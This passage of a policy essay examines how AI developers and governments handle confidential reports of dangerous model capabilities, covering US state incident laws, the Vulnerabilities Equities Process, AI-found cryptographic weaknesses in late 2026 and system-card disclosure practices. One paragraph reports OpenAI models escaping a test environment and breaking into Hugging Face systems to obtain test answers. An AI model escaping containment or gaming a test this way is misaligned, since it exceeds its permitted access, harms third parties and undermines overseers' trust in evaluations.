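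California's law does not name anyone with whom officials may share the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such limits confusing because these assessments are perhaps the most likely to matter for national security, which is a federal responsibility. They also note that the AI Act lets EU officials share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. In principle, the US federal government could therefore learn from the EU something about an American model that California had not shared with it.

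A more serious gap is that finding a dangerous capability does not in itself count as an incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of its four kinds require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

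Arnold and Llerena apply this definition to the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown flaw, then broke into the company's systems to get the test answers. They doubt that the laws would have required a report, because nobody was hurt and it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely used every means available. OpenAI explained its role voluntarily, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The EU Code would probably have covered the attack more easily, because it has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require deception.

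A finding made in testing, without an attack, fits the states' definition even less. It might appear in a quarterly summary, but only if the company decides that its internal use of the model creates a catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model would also have to give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that gives excellent advice to a human hacker who stays in charge doesn't do any of these things. The company also doesn't have to publish a report on a model it never releases.

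### What developers promise voluntarily

Developers' own policies, which could fill the gap, also tend to put governments ahead of the public. Under the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This information may include test results and plans for reducing the danger. Google says only that it may consider telling other outside organisations, and it makes no similar commitment to inform the public.

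Google publishes model cards, so the public is sometimes informed. But a card normally comes with a release, so there may be none for a model that a company holds back because of what it found. Even for released models, cards can come late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, according to Transformer.

Other companies have promised somewhat more. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's policy was to notify the US government when a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, and to publish the main results of its tests. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their own governments.

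These promises are hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps. Google's promise is similarly weak because Google decides whether a risk is material and unmitigated. A company that promises only to "aim" to tell a government can fail to do so without clearly breaking its promise. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation.

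### Why officials may be the right audience

There are good reasons to tell only officials. CISA can reach the manufacturers, and through them thousands of buildings, before attackers know to look, whereas a building owner who reads an announcement can update only their own building. Governments can also act quickly, as when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models the day after Amazon's call.

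Officials may also know things the developer can rarely find out, such as what well-funded attackers can already do. If an intelligence agency knows that a hostile state already breaks into buildings this way, secrecy protects little and the government should warn everyone. If nobody else is close to being able to do it, a few months of secrecy to make repairs could be extremely valuable.

Elected leaders can dismiss officials who handle a warning badly, and voters can remove the leaders, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company for publishing something reckless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of this argument in December when he said the government should decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. But he called encryption a special case because of the government's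 strong interest in it, so his argument doesn't necessarily apply to other capabilities.

Confidentiality may also make reports more honest. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists several things that discourage companies from reporting, including leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation. Testers may even fear prosecution, because getting a model to work out nuclear secrets might break the law, even if the aim is to prove that it can. A company that expects its report to become public is likely to have its lawyers remove tentative concerns, or it may decide not to run the test.

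Most people accept confidentiality in bank supervision. Examiners see a bank's weaknesses in detail but keep their ratings secret, partly because publishing a bad rating could cause a run on deposits.

### What outsiders can no longer judge

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. A Federal Reserve review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Depositors learned of the warnings and the weak supervision only after the bank had collapsed.

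Officials who receive a confidential report about an AI model may do nothing. This could be the right decision, if they have good evidence that the danger is small, or it could be neglect. Voters who don't know about the report can't tell which, so their power to vote officials out is of little use. Elections can hold officials accountable for the decision only if somebody outside the government eventually finds out.

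Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts asked how hard the test environment had been to escape and whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating. Arnold and Llerena report that many of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They expect any further investigation to go much better because these discussions were public.

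Suppose a safety report contains a serious error that each expert who reads it has a 5% chance of noticing. If ten officials read it, the chance that at least one notices is 40%. With 100 readers, it is over 99%. The real gain is smaller because experts share training and blind spots, but a few readers with security clearances probably have more of these in common than a large and varied public does.

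Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument in his essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He fears that a company will develop extremely powerful AI while only a small group of its own people and government officials know about its progress. He argues that too few experts would then be checking that the system was under control, and that the group would gain enormous power that nobody outside it could restrain. He and Dean Ball, another AI policy researcher, make a related point, quoted in *Transformer*, that careful regulation "is simply impossible" if the public and even many specialists don't know what companies are building.

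This objection is strong against keeping a whole development programme secret, but weaker against a company that announces a model's abilities and shares the dangerous details only with officials. In cases between these two, its strength depends largely on whether the public at least knows that the finding exists.

Confidential channels also give developers private influence. When only one company briefs officials, it chooses which results they see and how alarming they sound, and nobody with a different view can reply. It might exaggerate the danger of a competitor's model, or of open models in general, to get rules that suit it. Amazon's warning in June shows how this could happen, though it may not have been self-serving, since Amazon was a major investor in the company it reported. Officials acted within a day on a demonstration that eight other models could reproduce. The comparison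 with those models became public because Anthropic had a public shutdown to contest. If the government had quietly blocked an unreleased model on the same evidence, few outsiders would have known to check it.

Something like this may already be happening. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He says this is "like a secret regulatory regime" but thinks it reflects sensible planning. If he is right, the government may well have prevented serious harm, but it may also have blocked safe models or favoured one company over another. Outsiders can't tell, because they can't compare its decisions.

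### When the government wants to use what it learns

An agency that receives a report may have its own use for the finding. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the same flaw can matter to both jobs. According to a Reuters report carried by *The Jerusalem Post*, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result. The rule would let the agency warn defenders sooner, but also exploit a weakness before anyone else could repair it.

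The US government already has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies discover or acquire. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. They work roughly as follows:

1. An agency that has a flaw nobody has made public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies in the process. Any that has an interest in the flaw has five working days to say so and to argue for disclosure or secrecy.
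3. If they disagree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also Commerce and the Treasury.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker, normally within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

The board weighs a flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against how many people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. The rules state that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but outsiders can hardly check whether the board discloses most flaws. In 2025, the government released its first public figure, reporting that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. It did not say how many it had kept, so the 39 could be nearly all the flaws it reviewed or a small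 minority.

The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the process favours secrecy. He recalls Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys on many websites. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it, which the NSA denied. The public couldn't tell which account was true because it had only Bloomberg's anonymous sources and the NSA's denial to go on.

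A better documented case is EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft. The agency told Microsoft once it suspected that someone had stolen the attack, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to disable more than 200,000 computers worldwide, many of them in British hospitals. The NSA may have gathered valuable intelligence during those five years, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did. The people WannaCry harmed had no say in the decision to keep the flaw secret, and most were not American.

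Even this process would probably not cover an AI developer's report, because its rules concern flaws in particular products, whereas the report would describe an ability to find many flaws. Soghoian also doubts that the process applies to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The process allows for agreements with private companies that limit what the government may disclose. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests such agreements to reassure developers that their reports won't leak. An agreement meant to protect a company's secrets could therefore also give an agency a reason not to warn the public.

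The developer has some power because it can still tell the software's maintainers about a flaw it has reported, unless officials persuade or order it to keep quiet. When the NSA finds a flaw by itself, nobody else may know that there is a decision to make. The proposal also suggests that the government should give other countries credible signs that it won't turn a reported capability into a weapon, which seems hard to do if the report is secret.

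### Substitutes for public scrutiny

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that democracy requires openness, but that some policies citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. He concludes that officials may keep a secret if the decision to allow that kind of secrecy is public. For example, citizens can debate whether police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are.

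California's confidential summaries largely meet this standard. Legislators debated the rules for them in public, and anyone can read which reports companies must send and who may see them. Citizens who think the rules are too generous can campaign to change them. The unannounced blocking of models that VandeHei describes doesn't meet the standard, because the public has seen neither the rules for blocking nor a decision to keep those rules secret.

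People still can't tell from public rules whether officials follow them. Suppose CISA receives the report about building control systems in March 2027 and does nothing, and in November attackers use a similar model to shut off the heating in several hospitals. Defenders of confidentiality can point to several people who might reveal the March report.

Legislators are the most obvious overseers of confidential reporting, since they can question officials in closed session. But they have to know what to ask, and they may not be free to repeat the answer. In 2003, after a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. The public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* more than two years later. The lack of expert help would be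 a bigger problem for AI, because few legislators can judge a technical evaluation unaided. Oversight would work better if the responsible committee had its own security-cleared specialists and automatically received a list of all reports, including those on which officials took no action.

An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can read the files rather than rely on what officials choose to mention. The main weakness is that the government can obstruct or remove inspectors. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general judged a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump and Ukraine to be urgent, and the acting intelligence chief at first withheld it from Congress. The inspector told congressional committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and this was enough to force its release. Trump dismissed him the next year. An inspector could also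 tell Congress that the March report exists, but only after deciding to look for it.

The developer's employees would know about the report from the start. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But it covers only those whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, and the amendments removed contractors, who often carry out the tests. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

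These protections are also aimed at misconduct by the company, whereas in this example the company did what it should and the government failed. An employee who reports the problem to federal authorities may be writing to the office that ignored it. The state attorney general is a better choice, because SB 53 allows the warning to be passed on to the governor and the legislature. This route would become riskier if the NSA adopted another rule it is considering, which would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. People with clearances can go to prison for revealing classified information.

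Delayed publication can inform the public without relying on anyone's courage. After reviewing Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve released confidential supervisory documents along with its findings. The state laws provide for much less disclosure. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and will contain only anonymous totals of incidents. It would not include the March report, because the company reported a capability and not an incident. So few companies are large enough to fall under the law that officials may also struggle to give details without revealing which company they mean.

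Publication could instead depend on how long secrecy remains useful. The UK AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap held, anyone could have downloaded a model with the abilities in the March report by October. Keeping the report's existence secret would then have protected almost nobody. Officials could have published its date, the type of capability and their response, while still withholding unrepaired flaws in systems.

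A rule like this would need a final deadline, perhaps a year, because officials who had done nothing would have a strong reason to claim that the danger continued. Someone outside the agency would also have to approve any extension. The hospitals in the example would have received their warning in October, a month before the attack.

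## The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI reported privately to the US government affect almost everyone who uses the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately, using unreleased models. When the public learned of this in December, neither the companies nor government officials would say which encryption was affected.

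The finding shows a weakness in the mathematics, which people can avoid by switching to different mathematics. It also shows that AI models can now help discover such weaknesses, which will still be true after everyone has switched. A criminal who wants to read old messages cares mostly about the weakness, while a government deciding whether to pay for its own search can learn more from the news about the models.

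### What the mathematics protects

Two computers that share a secret key can scramble their messages with a symmetric cipher such as AES, the most widely used one. A browser and a bank that have never been in contact share no key, so they need public-key cryptography. Each key has a public half and a private half, and working out the private half from the public half means reversing a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to undo. For RSA, the oldest widely used system, the hard part is splitting a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies instead on a problem about points on a curve, and needs much shorter keys.

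Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret key and provides digital signatures, which prove that a bank's website is real or that an update comes from the software's maker. An attacker who breaks the key agreement can read private messages, including ones recorded earlier, and one who can forge signatures can pose as the bank or send out a false update. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto mentions bank logins, calls, Wi-Fi, cars and the electrical grid among the things that depend on cryptography.

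Large quantum computers would break both RSA and elliptic curves, so governments were already planning to replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such machines. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes how slow this has been in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later it told those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant methods. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first of those in 2024.

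Installing the new methods also takes years. An organisation has to find where it uses the old ones, often inside products it bought, and both ends of every connection have to support the replacement. Many devices check their updates with a key built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that some of this hardware may need replacing. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, quotes a colleague as saying that equipment bought today may still be running in twenty years.

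A bank can adopt a new signature method in a week, but an attacker can still use a forged signature of the old kind as long as customers' browsers accept it. Browsers can't stop accepting old signatures until nearly every other website has switched too, so the bank remains exposed until then.

In June, President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Their most important systems had to use the new methods for key exchange by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

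### From the rumours to the joint statement

In late November, before any announcement, people on social media speculated that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Others thought it was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase responded on November 28 that it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat. Nothing the companies or governments announced in the following week supports either rumour.

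By November 29, a group of 21 cryptographers had launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the group. Weis wrote that the group was independent and that people should not read his post as a hint, but the group's website already listed a "forthcoming" statement, which looked like a hint. The group had no stated authority and had not explained how it would choose what to review.

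The statement turned out to concern research that Anthropic published on November 30, in four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. One paper described a new quantum attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic had shown the results to the group and the government beforehand. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the group found that the attack does not break the standards. Bellovin wrote that it would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. The group expected the attack to improve, but advised people to continue moving to post-quantum methods.

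The findings became public two days later, on December 2, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that "frontier SI companies" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI) had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA called this, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, endorsed the call to upgrade.

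NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The same day, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were behind the NSA's warning. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

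On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming their role. By then, the public could piece together the following.

| Question | What the companies and officials had disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What kind are they? | Weaknesses in the mathematics, which have always existed |
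| Which systems do they affect? | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| How much would an attack cost? | No figure, only that there is no immediate threat to the public |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |
| What should people do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography faster |

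The companies also brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously than their written statements, because moving this quickly is expensive. The earlier date doesn't show how bad the weaknesses are, since a company that sells AI to banks and governments has other reasons to look careful.

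Two companies made their discoveries separately, within months of each other. A single discovery might have been a lucky accident, but two suggest that other developers with similar models will make such discoveries too, so defenders can't rely on secrecy for long.

### How outsiders guessed the target

Within hours of the NSA's warning, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda published a guess at what it concerned. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Browsers and messaging apps use these curves very widely. He inferred this from several clues:

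- The news came from AI companies and nobody mentioned progress in building quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.
- The NSA told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. Its examples included all elliptic curves except two larger ones, but not RSA.
- For systems that can't move yet, it suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap.
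- It accepted a widely available method that combines an old algorithm with a new one, although it had previously opposed such combinations.

Bellovin read the guidance much the same way and added that the models had apparently made no progress on factoring. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. Neither account is independent confirmation, because Bellovin relied partly on Valsorda and Schneier's source is anonymous.

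There is good reason to doubt the second clue. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA had not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems anyway, and that its guidance does not call them broken. The agency could have printed the same list if nobody had discovered anything. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that the 256-bit curves are the target, and thinks the NSA would have a 95% chance of printing this list if they are and a 60% chance if they aren't. The list then raises the reader's belief only to about 61%.

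The NSA's exceptions are more informative. It accepts 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment but makes no such exception for a 256-bit curve used on its own, even though the RSA is easier to break by the usual estimates. Old policy alone doesn't explain this very well. If we assume the NSA was three times as likely to make this choice if the curves are the target as if they aren't, the 61% rises to about 83%. These numbers are invented, and Valsorda's conclusion is still an inference, but it seems more likely than not to be right.

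Even if it is right, "broken" may only mean that an attack is substantially faster than the designers intended, which is how cryptographers use the word. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 steps. An attack that needed 2^100 steps would be a serious break, but it would still take 40 million years on a million machines that each perform a billion steps a second. At 2^80 steps it would take 38 years, and at 2^70 about two weeks. If the real attack is near the middle of this range, officials could truthfully describe it as no immediate threat and still worry, because making it 1,000 times faster would cut the time from decades to weeks.

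Attackers can read the clues as well as Valsorda can. The NSA could have hidden the target better by telling everyone to abandon RSA too, but then organisations that can't yet install the new methods would have had no stopgap. It is very hard to tell millions of people what to replace without strongly hinting at what is weak.

Other theories had much less evidence. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves when it stopped approving them in 2015, and admitted it only because AI could now find it. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts against this, though he might not know what the NSA had kept secret. The NSA could also have dropped the smaller curves just to get a larger margin of safety. Public evidence can't settle the matter, so the theory will probably survive.

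### What the silence cost

According to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), bitcoin had fallen to its lowest price in two years by December 3. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that other cryptocurrencies fell too, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets untouched for almost 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure address types within hours of the warning.

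Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve for its signatures, so if Valsorda is right, investors had a sound reason to sell, and a statement naming the curve might have caused a bigger fall. Vagueness is a more plausible explanation for any fear that spread to systems the discovery doesn't affect than for bitcoin's fall.

Some of the confusion was avoidable. On Monday, Anthropic announced that its results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which NIST's new standards use. On Wednesday, the government told everyone to adopt those standards quickly because of something AI companies had discovered. A reader who connected the two announcements could reasonably have decided to wait before adopting them. The companies explained only on Saturday that the private findings had nothing to do with the lattice papers. Officials could have said so on Wednesday and revealed almost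 nothing to attackers.

People who knew more made matters worse by hinting at it. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, posted: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, even though the NSA was recommending RSA as a stopgap. Shostack reports that Prince then backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack also finds not very clear.

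Soghoian blames the institutions that should have explained the problem. NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, named no algorithm in its statement and apparently addressed only the published lattice papers. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and if they speak, they risk losing access to information about the most important event of their careers. This left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information, even though many cryptographers consider it hostile.

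Soghoian fears that organisations will now attempt something like the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Companies made those repairs because they feared that old software would misread the date in 2000. A hurried change can take important systems down. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, and kept them for spying, it denied industry the time for an orderly move. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in decisions to keep weaknesses secret, which the Vulnerabilities Equities Process may not cover.

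His complaint about the experts is probably the most serious, because secrecy leaves few people to look for mistakes. Private reviewers can do some of this checking, and Whitehouse's confirmation suggests they have. But no outsider can check whether the attack is as expensive as the reassurances imply, or whether the recommended stopgaps would withstand a small variation on the attack.

Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. He called the move to post-quantum methods a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) advised ordinary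 users to keep their software up to date.

Joyce's and Soghoian's views are more compatible than they look. If this is a strategic priority, organisations have time to plan, and an official estimate of how much time would have prevented much of the panic Soghoian describes. Bellovin, discussing whom the NSA was addressing, points out that the agency protects some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much care who reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years. A hospital or a small bank falls somewhere between the two and has to work out for itself how long its data must stay secret.

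### What the silence may buy

The companies defend their testing by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding them, since secrecy can only delay adversaries who will find them anyway.

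How much a delay helps depends on what the encryption is used for. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its old encryption methods, and its records must stay private for 20. A hostile state would be able to use the attack in two years if the companies published it, or in six if they kept it secret and the state had to rediscover it.

| | Attack stays secret (usable in six years) | Attack published (usable in two years) |
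|---|---|---|
| Records sent today | Readable for the last 14 of their 20 years | Readable for the last 18 |
| Records sent in year three | Safe until year six | Readable at once |
| Forged signatures | None, because nobody accepts the old ones after year four | Possible for two years |

Secrecy prevents all the forgeries but only some of the spying, because the state can record messages now and read them later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. The only way to limit this spying is to stop sending messages under the old encryption, so a quick public warning helps more than secrecy does. The government issued a warning without revealing the method, which seems a sensible way to both prevent forgeries and limit spying.

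The hospital's four years may be optimistic, though. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the start of 2031 as the American and British goal for upgrading. Secrecy might not last nearly that long, because open models closely trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap could be wider here, since the models that made these discoveries are unreleased and mathematics is a different skill from cybersecurity. But even a two-year gap would protect Anthropic and OpenAI, which plan to finish upgrading by mid-2027, much better than it would protect a hospital.

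The companies are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This should slow criminals, but it will also hinder independent cryptographers who want to test whether the stopgaps are safe, unless the companies give them special access.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic published in July

Four months earlier, Anthropic had published two other cryptographic findings in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found one weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature method, and another in a simplified version of AES.

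HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In about 60 hours, and at a cost of roughly $100,000, Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

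The other attack concerns AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Researchers study weakened versions like this to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible in practice. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was right.

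Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave the government and industry partners advance copies. On July 28 it released both papers, working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences, and suggested that academia, government and industry should answer that question together. The December weaknesses were nearly such a case, and the response the public saw came mostly from companies and officials.

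### Which differences could justify the secrecy

The clearest difference is that nobody depended on HAWK or seven-round AES. HAWK's designers could change or withdraw their proposal, so a few weeks' notice was enough. The private findings affect systems already in use, and their huge number of owners will need years to respond. That is a strong reason to treat the private findings differently, but the lattice papers show it can't be the whole explanation.

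| Finding | Is the affected system in use? | Can anyone carry out the attack? | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No | Yes, on the smallest version | Paper and working code |
| Seven-round AES | No, only full AES is | No | Paper and the model's reasoning |
| Lattices | Yes, in NIST's new standards | No | Four papers with machine-checked proofs |
| The private findings | Yes | Withheld | Warnings and a joint statement |

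Anthropic published a practical attack on something nobody used and an impractical attack on a kind of mathematics that people do use. Of the findings in the table, only those it kept private may involve a practical attack on something in use. If the company has followed a consistent rule about what to publish, it probably believes that the private attack is feasible for somebody or could soon become so. This inference rests on four cases, and the government's wishes may have mattered more than any rule of Anthropic's.

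The attacks also differ in how dangerous an improvement would be. If another researcher makes the attack on seven-round AES 1,000 times faster, full AES is still safe and cryptographers have learned something. The same improvement to an attack on a curve in daily use could expose bank connections before banks have replaced the curve. This justifies withholding the method even if the current version requires too much computation for anyone to use.

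Withholding the dates is harder to defend. Rival developers might learn a little from them about how quickly the models are improving, but attackers could make almost no use of them. Outsiders need the dates to judge whether the companies reported promptly, as they claim, and whether officials then waited too long to warn anyone else.

On July 28, Anthropic described the attacks on HAWK and AES as the strongest it had found to date. If that was accurate, it discovered or confirmed the more serious weakness after that date, at most 18 weeks before the NSA's warning. There is no similar evidence of OpenAI's timing, or of when either company told the government.

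## How system cards have chosen between detail and vagueness

Cryptographic discoveries are rare, but developers decide what to withhold every time they write a system card. The cards only partly follow the pattern one would expect, which is to write openly about hacking, because people can repair software, and more guardedly about biology, because dangerous facts there remain dangerous after publication.

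### What the cards contain

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, while the text of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) takes up seven pages. The table compares their biological and cyber sections. It also includes what OpenAI published on September 1 about Astra's hacking ability, two days before the full card.

| | Mythos Preview, biology | Mythos Preview, cyber | Grok 4, biology | Grok 4, cyber | Astra announcement, cyber |
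|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict | Below the higher threshold, unsure about the lower | None | None, only "low risk" overall | None, only "low risk" overall | Critical |
| Scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Human baselines | Yes | One estimate of an expert's time | For two of three tests | In words only | None |
| Test design | Detailed | Detailed | Brief | Brief | Brief |
| Results without safeguards | Yes | No, by the card's general rule | Yes | Yes | From a version with fewer restrictions |
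| Concrete examples | Typical mistakes only | Attacks on repaired Firefox flaws | None | None | Attacks described in general terms |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Yes, mostly from unnamed experts | Yes, unnamed | None | One sentence, unnamed | None |
| Reason for what is left out | Yes | For some of it | None | None | Two flaws still need repair |

The strangest gap is in the first row. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale largely because of its hacking ability, but did not state in the card whether that ability crossed a threshold. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. Readers were left to judge the threshold themselves, and Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* placed the model at or near "ASL-3" in cybersecurity, although Anthropic had stopped using those levels as capability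 thresholds two months earlier.

Scores can mislead readers who don't know how the test was designed. On a set of virology questions, xAI reports 60% for the version of Grok 4 that programmers use and 71% for the web version, while Anthropic reports 57% for Mythos Preview. These scores aren't comparable, because xAI used only the questions without images and Anthropic's version included images. A reader who didn't know this could conclude that a model anyone could use in 2025 knew more virology than one that Anthropic restricted in 2026.

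Both companies also compare their scores with the same expert average of about 22%, which Anthropic gives for the version of the test with images. If the average comes from that version, xAI's claim of "superhuman performance" is based on comparing a model and people who answered different sets of questions. xAI also doesn't explain why the web version of its model scored 11 points higher. If that model could search the internet, the test partly measured how well it looks things up.

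### Measurements in biology, examples in cybersecurity

Judged by length, biology gets more detail than cybersecurity. In the Mythos Preview card, biology and chemistry together take up about 13 pages, and cybersecurity takes up seven. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the biological part has separate sections for the tests that inform the High and Critical thresholds, while the cyber part has one only for Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) lists the biological part as pages 7 to 22.

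Much of this space describes measurements. In one trial in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic asked PhD biologists with no weapons experience to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, a procedure that was already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin it. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, while ten using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

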